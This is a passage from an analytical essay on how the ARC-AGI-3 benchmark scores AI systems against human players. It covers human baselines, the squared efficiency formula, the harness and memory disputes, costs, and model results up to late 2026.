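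$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26$$

so about a quarter of such games would pass the test. ARC Prize says that most games had five or more finishers, which makes it unlikely that many are this hard.

Comparing humans with a machine would require the average RHAE of everyone who played. The published table doesn't give this average, but it lists how far each player got in the five public games that exactly ten people tried, which is enough to calculate an upper limit for those games. A player's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, however few moves the player made.

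| Game | Finished, out of 10 | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 | 44% |

Across the five games, the average player could have scored at most 67%, and must have scored lower because many players also took more actions than the baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that the benchmark doesn't measure machines and humans on the same scale. In headlines that put "humans 100%" next to "AI below 1%", the human figure was the share of games that at least one person had finished, while the AI figure measured how efficiently one system had played all of them. The gap between the machine and a typical person was still enormous, but it was smaller than 99 points. A machine that scores 60% has therefore not necessarily done worse than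 the average participant.

These figures may not carry over to the hidden games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as harder for both people and machines. But ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder than the 55 semi-private ones, and that models should be expected to score higher on the semi-private set. ARC Prize has released human data only for the public games, so outsiders can't check which description is more accurate for people.

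### The change of baseline in April 2026

When the benchmark launched, the baseline on each level was the number of actions the second-best human player took. ARC Prize skipped the best player to keep a fluke from setting the baseline. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026).

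The median here is the middle person among those who completed the level, ranked from fewest actions to most. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses what it calls the "upper median", the person in the middle two who took more actions. With four people, that is the third.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes, both drawn from nearly a million scorecards that people had submitted for the public games. The first was that luck could affect scores. On at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution. If the second-best person had happened to choose well, someone who chose badly would lose a lot of credit even if they played flawlessly afterward.

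The second reason was the old cap, which gave players no extra credit for beating the baseline. A player could beat it by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. With the cap raised to 115%, extra credit from the other levels can make up for one weak level.

The effect of changing the baseline depends on how much the players' action counts differ. Suppose six people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 33, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is the second-best count, 24, and the new one is the upper median, 33. A machine that takes 33 actions would have scored 53% on the level under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. But if only two or three people complete a level, the second-best count is also the upper median, so the baseline doesn't change. The switch should therefore have made no difference on the final levels of five of the 25 public games (bp35, g50t,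 ka59, sp80 and su15).

ARC Prize put the net effect of the change at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That is plausible for the AI systems of the time, which completed very few levels, but surprisingly small for people. The change can't explain much of the gap between AI and people at launch, since every model listed in the revised paper still scored 0.50% or less. It matters more for systems that complete nearly every level, as the best ones later did. Whether such a system counts as reaching human parity can depend on whether it has to match the second-best person or the median one.

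### Criticisms of the scoring

ARC Prize rejected or revised any game that people found too difficult, so the benchmark contains only tasks that suit human minds, and people could be expected to do well. The foundation aims to find gaps between people and machines, and selecting games this way is a reasonable way to show that one exists. But a low score doesn't show that a machine learns less efficiently than people *in general*, since nobody has compared them on a neutral sample of tasks. A high score is, if anything, more impressive because the games favour people.

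Squaring the ratio is harder to justify as a measure of efficiency. We would normally call a player who takes twice as many actions as another half as efficient, but squaring makes that a quarter. ARC Prize replies that a plain ratio gives too much credit to wasteful play and doesn't separate nearly human performance from clearly worse performance. It wants the score to penalise machines that try options blindly until something works.

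ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit* introduced both the squaring and the level weights on 9 March 2026, only 16 days before launch. The outline that ARC Prize published in August 2025 had compared action counts without mentioning squaring. The results of the preview competition suggest why ARC Prize added it. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise relied heavily on trial and error. It used about 256,000 actions, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games, and a harsher formula was one way to keep random search from scoring well.

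The squaring changes how progress toward parity looks, but not the point at which a single level reaches it, because 1 squared is still 1. A system that finishes every level with four times the baseline number of actions scores about 6%. If it halves its actions it scores 25%, and if it halves them again it scores 100%. The formula may therefore be part of the reason scores on this benchmark rise so suddenly.

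A related complaint is that the score mixes completion with efficiency. A machine could get 25% by finishing every game in twice as many actions as the baseline, or by playing a quarter of the games perfectly and failing the first level of all the others. The second result is much stronger evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence, because it can't learn most of the games at all, while the first machine can learn every game slowly. The headline score is the same in both cases, but readers can tell them apart by checking the replays of the machines' runs that ARC Prize publishes.

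The cap has the opposite problem of giving little credit for doing better than people. In ARC Prize's example, a machine finds a way to win a level in two actions when the baseline is 20. Without a cap, that level would dominate the game's score. With the cap, a machine that needs slightly fewer actions than people on every level and one that needs a tenth as many both score 100%. That is fine for testing whether a machine has reached the human level, but it makes the benchmark useless for measuring how far beyond that level a machine has gone.

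The human baseline and the model's score are also both somewhat noisy. The baseline on a level may depend on two or three people, and ARC Prize scores a model on a single run. An outside panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the general scoring method but not each result. Its review therefore doesn't measure how much a particular score would change if ARC Prize repeated the test.

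### Which human does a machine have to match?

Only people who completed a level can set its baseline, so the comparison becomes more selective as a game goes on. Thirteen people tried the game su15, for example. Eight completed the third level and six the fourth, but only three completed any of the remaining five. The baseline is the fourth-best result of six on the fourth level, and the second-best of three on each level after that. Those last five levels make up 78% of the game's score because later levels have larger weights.

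ARC Prize's documentation describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance". The word "proficient" matters because the typical participant in su15 did not finish, and a machine gets most of its score by matching people who did.

People who never complete a level have no action count for it, which is a practical reason to leave them out. If ARC Prize ranked them last and took the upper median of everyone, the middle player in 19 of the 25 public games would not have completed the final level, so there would be no human action count for that level to compare a machine's with. ARC Prize could still report human completion rates next to the efficiency score, to show how often people succeed as well as how efficiently.

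ARC Prize takes a new median for each level, so the baseline is a composite of different players rather than one real person. The median player on one level may be among the slowest on the next. Matching the baseline on every level is therefore harder than being average overall, although the 115% cap partly offsets this.

A machine can score 100%, and so learn as efficiently as ARC Prize requires, while taking more moves than the best newcomers. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the lowest action count any participant achieved on each level, and an "optimal playthrough" by someone who already knows the game. The difference between the two shows roughly how many moves even the best newcomers use to learn how the game works.

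The participants came from the general public, with various jobs and levels of education, and ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles. But they all could get to a testing centre in San Francisco on a weekday and wanted to spend 90 minutes there for about $130. ARC Prize calls the group that tested each game "a small uncontrolled panel". Its results can support the claim that ordinary people can learn these games, but they are weak evidence of how many moves a typical person would need.

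A machine that scores 100% has therefore matched the efficiency of the middle performer among people who succeeded, but has succeeded far more consistently than they did. It has to finish all 55 semi-private games, whereas a participant could abandon a confusing game after six minutes and go on to another. Most human attempts at the public games ended before the last level.

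## What does counting only actions leave out?

The human baseline and the machine's score are both based on the number of moves, so they don't show how long a player thought before moving, what the thinking cost, or how much the player already knew when the game began.

ARC Prize chose this deliberately. *ARC-AGI-3* names four resources that an intelligent system might use sparingly: data (the number of game states it has to see), time, computation and risk. The foundation then made an "opinionated decision" to fold all four into action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs on first meeting a game. It gives three reasons:

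1. Counting moves penalises brute force. A system that blindly tries options scores worse than one that quickly works out the game and plans.
2. It accounts for data and risk, because a player that makes fewer moves runs into fewer hazards and needs less experience of the game.
3. It allows a direct comparison with people.

The second reason holds for data. It holds less well for risk, because a player who makes a fatal mistake loses only the wasted moves, while mistakes outside a game can do far more harm. None of the three reasons explains how a count of moves accounts for time or computation.

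For the previous benchmark, ARC Prize argued that cost per task was the most directly comparable measure of efficiency between people and machines, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). It still plots cost next to the score on its leaderboard, so readers can look up some of what the score omits.

### Thinking between moves

The first reason applies only to brute force inside the game. Since thinking and tool use between moves aren't counted, a system can try any number of options in a simulation.

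In a maze made entirely of two-way forks, a player makes five choices to reach one of 32 ends, only one of which is the exit. The whole maze is visible, and each move takes the player along one passage. A player who explores by moving through the maze and turns back at every dead end needs 62 moves on average. A second player, who knows how movement works, first runs the same search in a simulation, which takes 62 simulated moves on average, and then reaches the exit in five real moves. If the human baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 62 scores 2.6% on the level, and one who takes five gets the maximum of 115%.

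A third player notices that the correct passage at every fork has a blue mark. This player also takes five moves, without searching.

If the maze is 20 forks deep, the third player makes 20 easy choices, while the second has to simulate about two million moves on average. Both then walk the shortest route, so their action counts are identical, and only the amount of computation distinguishes the player who understood the maze from the one who searched it.

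The second player still had to understand the game's rules, because a simulation is useful only if its rules are right. In an unfamiliar game, the player has to learn those rules from real moves or already know them. So a low action count is good evidence that a player has an accurate model of the game, but little evidence of how the player used the model to find a plan.

Real systems mix search and learning. ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, using a harness that could run code. Astra wrote a maze solver, added combat rules in a second program and moving patrols in a third, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The solvers automate search, but extending them as new mechanics appeared required learning.

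*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) measured how much computation it takes to save moves. Rodionov gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the 25 public games under two sets of instructions. One version of the agent had to keep written notes about how each game worked. The other also had to write a simulator, simplify it repeatedly and check that it reproduced every earlier frame exactly. Both could run code, and both completed all 183 levels at the highest reasoning setting.

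The version with notes took 10,111 actions and the version with a simulator took 7,758, compared with a total human baseline of 17,135. The simulator version took 23% fewer actions than the notes version but used 3.4 times as much computation, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) weighted by price. The score rose by less than three points, from 95.97% to 98.77%.

More computation during play doesn't explain everything, however. An older model, GPT-5.4, scored only 34% with written notes at a lower reasoning setting, even though it used more than twice as much computation as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96%. Rodionov had changed some of the surrounding software between those runs, and familiarity may account for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score, since it came out after the games were public. He also ran each game only once per condition.

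In a smaller test, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the first level of ls20 in 12 actions when it had a picture and a description of the screen's parts, and in 6 when it could also write and run search code. The human baseline is about 10. These were single trials, but they show how uncounted computation can move a system from worse than the human baseline to better.

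Thinking doesn't count as an action for people either, but human participants had to stop after 30 minutes and had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The median run in Rodionov's experiments took 4 hours and 26 minutes, and the longest took more than 53 hours. Two players with the same action count may therefore have done very different amounts of thinking. The runs include several models and many difficult games, so they don't show how long a good system needs.

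ARC Prize limits computation in its prize competition, where each entry gets one graphics processor and nine hours for the entire hidden set. The official leaderboard for commercial models has no comparable limit.

### What a player knows before the first move

Chollet's formula divides by a learner's prior knowledge plus its experience of the task. Counting actions roughly measures the experience but leaves out the prior knowledge.

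This could reverse a ranking. In the earlier invented example, the program whose developer had built in 90% of the solution came last by Chollet's formula. But it had the least left to learn, so it would probably need the fewest moves and get the highest ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize's rules on novelty and core knowledge limit what a game requires a player to know, but they don't stop a player from knowing more.

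Language models are trained on far more language than any person hears or reads. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) puts a child's exposure at less than 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, an 18-year-old has heard fewer than 140 million. Reading for an hour every day from the age of six would bring the total to only about 200 million, so Qwen3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many words.

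Counting what people *see* reverses the comparison. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. At that rate, a four-year-old has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual data, which is close to the size of Qwen3's training text. By 18, a person has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has received about seven times as much data as that text contains.

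Neither total measures how much useful knowledge a player brings to a game. Most of what we see is nearly the same as what we saw a moment earlier, and most text has nothing to do with moving shapes around a grid. Nobody knows how to measure the relevant part for a person or a large model. A model probably benefits from having read about search algorithms and game design, and a person from years of practice at seeing objects. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first frame of ls20 as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. When it received a picture instead, it needed 12 to 24.

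Evolution also gave people priors. Our ancestors had to track objects, find their way around and guess what other animals would do, and natural selection favoured brains that did these things well. One could therefore regard a model's training as a fast substitute for evolution, in which case it would be unfair to count the training data against the model while ignoring our evolutionary history.

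This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extensive training disqualifies a machine. Chollet's formula counts the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, whether it came from ancestors or from text. But the reply doesn't show that people and models start with equal knowledge. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. So evolution can have passed on only a little detailed knowledge that way, none of it about computer games. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte each, and its training text probably included game guides and the source code of puzzle games.

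Adults also bring much that they have learned rather than inherited, and many participants had presumably played video games. The benchmark therefore compares an experienced adult with an extensively trained model, and it doesn't count the earlier learning of either. This is reasonable if the milestone is about how efficiently an already experienced learner picks up something new. But the result doesn't show whether the machine became such a learner as efficiently as a child does.

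### Money and energy

ARC Prize puts the cost of human testing at about $12.78 per attempted game. This is the lowest session fee divided by nine games, without the $5 bonuses. ARC Prize also published the total cost of testing Astra at each reasoning setting. If each total covers one run of the 55 semi-private games, the costs per game are as follows:

| Harness and reasoning setting | Total cost | Cost per game | Multiple of $12.78 |
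|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | $49,791 | $905 | 71 |
| Standard, maximum | $26,098 | $475 | 37 |
| Provider Adapter, none | $23,457 | $426 | 33 |
| Provider Adapter, high | $18,817 | $342 | 27 |
| Provider Adapter, maximum | $17,332 | $315 | 25 |

Astra's best score came from the Provider Adapter run at the high setting, which cost about 27 times as much per game as a human attempt. But people completed only 42% of their attempts at the public games, while Astra completed nearly every game. At that human completion rate, and with the bonus included, each completed human game costs about $35, so Astra was about ten times as expensive.

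With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also cost less at each higher reasoning setting, from none to the maximum. Plausibly, a system that thinks before it moves finishes in fewer moves and so needs fewer requests to the model. Computation and actions can therefore fall together, whereas in Rodionov's comparison one replaced the other.

The energy comparison is much more lopsided. ARC Prize assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which puts the brain's energy at 0.067 cents per attempted game. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times as much, but that price also covers hardware, staff and possibly profit, while the brain estimate prices only the brain's energy, as electricity, and leaves out food and the rest of the body. ARC Prize gives no energy figure for Astra, but if electricity made up just 1% of its price, Astra would still have used about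 5,000 times as much energy per game as a brain.

Prices are a poor basis for a permanent milestone because they change fast. On ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per task and 87.5% at $4,560. A later Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 84.7% at 17 cents per task. Costs on ARC-AGI-3 may fall in the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a self-reported score from July 2026 of 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986, or about $119 per game, although these games are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones.

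AI could therefore reach a milestone based on cost because chips became cheaper, without any change in how it learns. This is a good reason to keep money out of the score, but a weaker reason to leave out computation, which ARC Prize could report separately in tokens or energy.

### Efficient play and good reasoning

Even if the score included these costs, it would not show whether a system had reasoned well. Kim and Kim (2026) write in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that human-like efficiency "should not be treated as a normative definition of good reasoning". Action counts can reveal differences that completion rates miss, but they don't show what a system learned or why it changed its approach.

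Some good habits even lower the score. If a level's baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 12, using two to check a rule, scores 69% instead of 100%. A player who guesses the rule correctly loses nothing. Luck should mostly average out over 55 games, but the penalty for checking remains. Outside a game, where a wrong assumption may have serious consequences, we would often prefer the player who checks.

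Kim and Kim propose testing directly whether a system responds to evidence. They use r11l, the game with a disc suspended between two movable pieces. Suppose a system believes that the white piece can move and the dark grey one is fixed. An examiner makes several copies of this situation, gives each copy the same computing budget, and changes what happens next:

- In one copy, a click on the grey piece makes the two pieces swap roles. The system should give up its belief that the grey piece is fixed.
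- In another, a click on an empty cell moves the white piece there. The system should keep its belief about the white piece.
- In a third, a click on an obstacle moves neither piece, which is irrelevant to both beliefs.
- A final copy provides no new evidence.

A system that learns from evidence should revise only the belief that the evidence contradicts. A system that keeps clicking until something works may also win the level, but its behaviour shouldn't follow this pattern. Kim and Kim offer the test as an illustration and don't report results for any model. They also acknowledge that different internal processes could produce the same behaviour. Still, the test would help show whether a system revised its ideas or just kept searching, which action counts can't show.

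A high score shows human efficiency in one sense, because the system needs no more interaction with an unfamiliar game than the people who set the baseline. That is valuable when trying things out is expensive or dangerous. A chemist with a very small sample, for example, might gladly pay for hours of computation to avoid one wasted experiment. But the score doesn't measure whether a machine learns with as little thought, time, energy or previous experience as a person, and on the available figures, Astra costs considerably more.

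## Have AI systems reached human efficiency on these tasks?

The best AI systems now match, and usually beat, the people who set the human baseline if only moves count. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached this level with memory features that OpenAI also uses in its own products. It scored 62.7% without those features.

| Date | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
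| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | Purpose-built program | 3 hidden preview games | 12.58% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 55 semi-private | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 55 semi-private | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 55 semi-private | 30.16% |
| 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 25 public | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 55 semi-private | 62.7% |
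| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 55 semi-private | 99.9% |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 55 semi-private | 97.46% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 55 semi-private | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 55 semi-private | 99.09% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 55 semi-private | 100.00% |

The name "Standard" is recent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the official set-up at launch as having no harness, because every model got the same short prompt and no tools.

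### From brute force to 30%

The 12.58% came from a program built for the preview games, so the 0.50% seven months later wasn't a decline. ARC Prize tested eight entries on three hidden games and compared their action counts with preliminary human data. In the public game vc33, StochasticGoose clicked nearly 350 times without effect before learning what responds to a click. Blind Squirrel took second place by completing 13 levels and scored 6.71%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, with about a ninth as many actions as Blind Squirrel. ARC Prize concluded that action efficiency "reveals a clear divide between human-level and AI-level performance".

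General models did far worse at launch. Against the median human baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.4%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize investigated why by writing a winning strategy for each public game and having coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning.

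In July the record rose to 7.78% with GPT-5.6 Sol and then to 30.16% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, and that the foundation had time to test only one reasoning setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and came up with equations for reflections by itself.

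### The dispute over memory

Five days after Opus 5 took the record, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. OpenAI's staff could not understand why a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed scored low on small puzzle games. They looked through its attempts and found two problems.

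The first was that after every move, the harness threw away the model's hidden reasoning and kept only its short visible reply. In r11l, for example, a model might work out that the disc always sits midway between the diamonds, then reply with only a click. On the next turn it would see the click and the new screen but would have to work out the midpoint rule again.

The second problem was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that is only about 42 frames. The human baselines for the 183 public levels average about 94 moves. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level, along with any notes it had made then and not repeated, long before it reached the end.

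OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

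Sol's 38.3% came from the 25 public games and Opus 5's 30.16% from the hidden ones, so the scores do not show that Sol was better, although some coverage presented them that way. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so its improved score would probably have been lower on the hidden games too.

ARC Prize first replied that it produces official scores with one standardised approach and no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. If so, the official comparison favoured Opus 5 from the start.

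Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format. He allowed general-purpose settings, provided that they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

This rule is sensible for comparing machines with people, because it excludes the engineer's knowledge of the games and lets the system work as it normally does. It is less useful for comparing different companies' models, so ARC Prize decided to publish results both with a common interface and with each provider's own memory features.

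### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, both with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and with the Provider Adapter, which keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
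| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 percentage points, so even the lowest of these scores is less than two games short of 100%. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six runs, and nothing suggests that the high setting is really better than the maximum setting.

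With the Standard harness, reasoning effort greatly affected scores, but more effort didn't always raise them. Astra scored twice as high at the "none" setting as at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that "none" turns off only hidden reasoning, so the model reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" its reasoning was hidden and wasn't kept.

If the "none" setting produced little or no hidden reasoning, retaining that reasoning can't explain why the score jumped from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of the gain would have to come from keeping or summarising the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize's results don't show which change was responsible, because it changed how both the reasoning and the rest of the conversation were handled at the same time.

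ARC Prize compared 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. The runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third as long overall.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra was using the Provider Adapter and Sol the Standard harness. She adds that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

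Her headline goes too far, though. With the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points more than Sol, the previous model, and the adapter added another 37. Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's July test, even with similar memory features and on games that seem to have been easier for it. Astra needed the adapter to reach human parity, but the adapter would not have brought Sol close to it.

### Harnesses built for the games

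Chollet's rule excludes harnesses like the one from Duke University, which ARC Prize commissioned before launch. It let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves, so the model didn't need to keep every frame in its context. The researchers developed the harness on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and with it a model completed all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then tested it on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. There, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but the score on bp35 stayed at 0%.

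The tr87 result shows that the model could read the frames and operate the controls, so the game's format was not the reason its score had been zero. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness therefore carried over to one new game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35, a hard game that only two of 14 people finished. These results don't quite show that the success of purpose-built harnesses on familiar games fails to carry over to unfamiliar ones, though ARC Prize took them as clear evidence of this.

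The better argument for excluding such harnesses is that their designers can do some of the learning for the model, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize nevertheless expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial products. Its example was prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Something similar seems to have happened with memory. The Duke harness and the Provider Adapter both help a model use a long history, but OpenAI built its version for general use.

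ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners that lets the model run code in a sandbox. Besides the maze solver for tu93, Astra built programs for reading the board, searching for solutions and planning. In longer games, it also wrote small libraries. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Giving a model more tools isn't enough by itself to reach human efficiency. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and code tools, and reported a score of 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

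Memory that carries over between attempts can also make the comparison with people unfair. Agno, an agent software company, reports in *ARC-AGI Arcade* that one of Google's smaller Gemini models scored 37% when it started without notes and 96% when it started with notes on what another model had learned. These are the vendor's own figures. If the notes covered the same games, the second score shows mainly that the model could follow good notes. Human participants could remember what had happened earlier in a game, but nobody gave them a previous player's solution.

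### How Astra compares with people

At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. The score doesn't reflect most of this advantage because of the 115% cap. A lead that large suggests that Astra would also often beat the second-best participant, the standard at launch, but ARC Prize doesn't report that comparison.

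With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, well below the people who set the baseline but probably above the typical participant, who gave up on many games. Using ARC Prize's records of human play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is plausible because the average player could have scored at most 67% on the five public games with exactly ten players. The comparison is only rough because Astra's score comes from other games.

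The strongest models tend either to fail a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, a pattern ARC Prize describes as "binary-like". Once such a model has worked out how a game works, it generally needs no more moves than a person would. ARC Prize did not expect this before launch, when it thought that an AI system might solve a game but need much more exploration than a person. Brute-force programs do still need much more exploration.

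The overall scores show a similar split. ARC Prize's *Results* gives ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models or model families tested between July and November 2026. Ten scored about 10% or less, six scored more than 96%, and three fell in between. The squared formula exaggerates the split, and the models may not all have used the same harness, so this is only supporting evidence.

If the pattern holds, the efficiency part of the milestone was easier to meet than its supporters assumed, and the hard part was working out the rules and the goal at all. Counting actions still identifies systems that win by trying everything, but it adds little to the completion rate for strong models.

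Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. In the game s5i5, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the screen coordinates of each control. It also wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning lengthen the mechanism in colour 8, then shorten the one in colour 10. In wa30, it kept a turn counter and noted where the player was, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models keep similar notes, but found Astra's shorthand unusually precise and compact.

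Brevity is useful with the Standard harness, where anything the model leaves out of its notes may be lost. The notes also show that Astra was tracking the parts of the game that mattered, unlike a program that clicks at random. But ARC Prize chose these examples for their quality, and they don't show how often Astra's notes were wrong.

### The scores since October

Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% in October. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00%. *Results* gives one score per model without identifying the harness used. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6, the family that includes Astra, fits the Provider Adapter result, not the 62.7% from the Standard harness, so the October and November scores probably also come from the Provider Adapter.

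One of these newer models may have reached 100% with the Standard harness too, or all of them may still be close to Astra's 62.7%. The single column of scores doesn't show which.

Models from more than one company have achieved near-perfect scores, but such scores are still far from universal. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Unless a difference in harness accounts for most of that gap, the games in ARC-AGI-3 require something that the older puzzles do not.

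### The competition on the fully private games

All the scores for commercial systems come from the semi-private games, not the fully private ones used in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) names that competition's three leading entries as of 30 June and describes their methods, but gives no scores.

The Duck, the winning entry from Tufa Labs, uses an open model with 27 billion parameters. Like the Duke harness, it lets the model play by writing and running Python. It discards old messages when the conversation gets too long, as the official harness did in July, but the model can also read the game state from Python variables. The second- and third-place entries show a 31-billion-parameter model pictures of the board and have it return its next moves in a fixed format. Both keep a running set of reflections on the game.

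Adding tools and other features to the model often didn't help. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model play worse, and credited its progress to better base models and using images. The third-place entry, "forge", can generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had all such additions turned off. Its author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the competition leaderboard.

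The competition therefore somewhat supports ARC Prize's view that elaborate harnesses are a poor substitute for a capable model. It doesn't yet show whether any system has reached human efficiency on the fully private games. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency on average across all the private environments, but the published commercial results cover half of them.

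### Is it the model or the model with its memory?

On the semi-private games, Astra with its memory features has reached human parity. For Astra with the Standard harness, the answer is no.

The first result is the better comparison with people. Human participants had no notes or code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. They would have done much worse if they had lost their thoughts after each move and kept only what they had said aloud. The Provider Adapter gives a model roughly the continuity that a person has naturally. It also meets Chollet's conditions, since OpenAI developed the features it uses for ordinary products. ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of what a *system* can learn, which gives no reason to exclude the system's memory.

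ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Astra's lower score reflects a real weakness. A person who knew they would forget everything except their notes would probably write better notes, and a very capable system should do the same. But the harness tests how well a system copes without its normal memory, and ARC Prize never asked its human participants to do that.

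One clear advantage of the Standard harness is that outsiders can read everything the model carries forward. The Provider Adapter hides part of Astra's memory even from ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could also run hidden tools behind its interface. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so with Astra, but the claim of human parity depends partly on trusting the company whose model is being tested.

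## Are the tasks still new to a system trained on similar ones?

Since a player who already knows how a game works can win in few moves without learning anything, the milestone depends on the games being new to the system. "New" can mean at least three things:

- **A new game.** The system has never met r11l, though it may have played a thousand games like it.
- **A new kind of game.** The system has had no practice at wordless grid puzzles with hidden goals.
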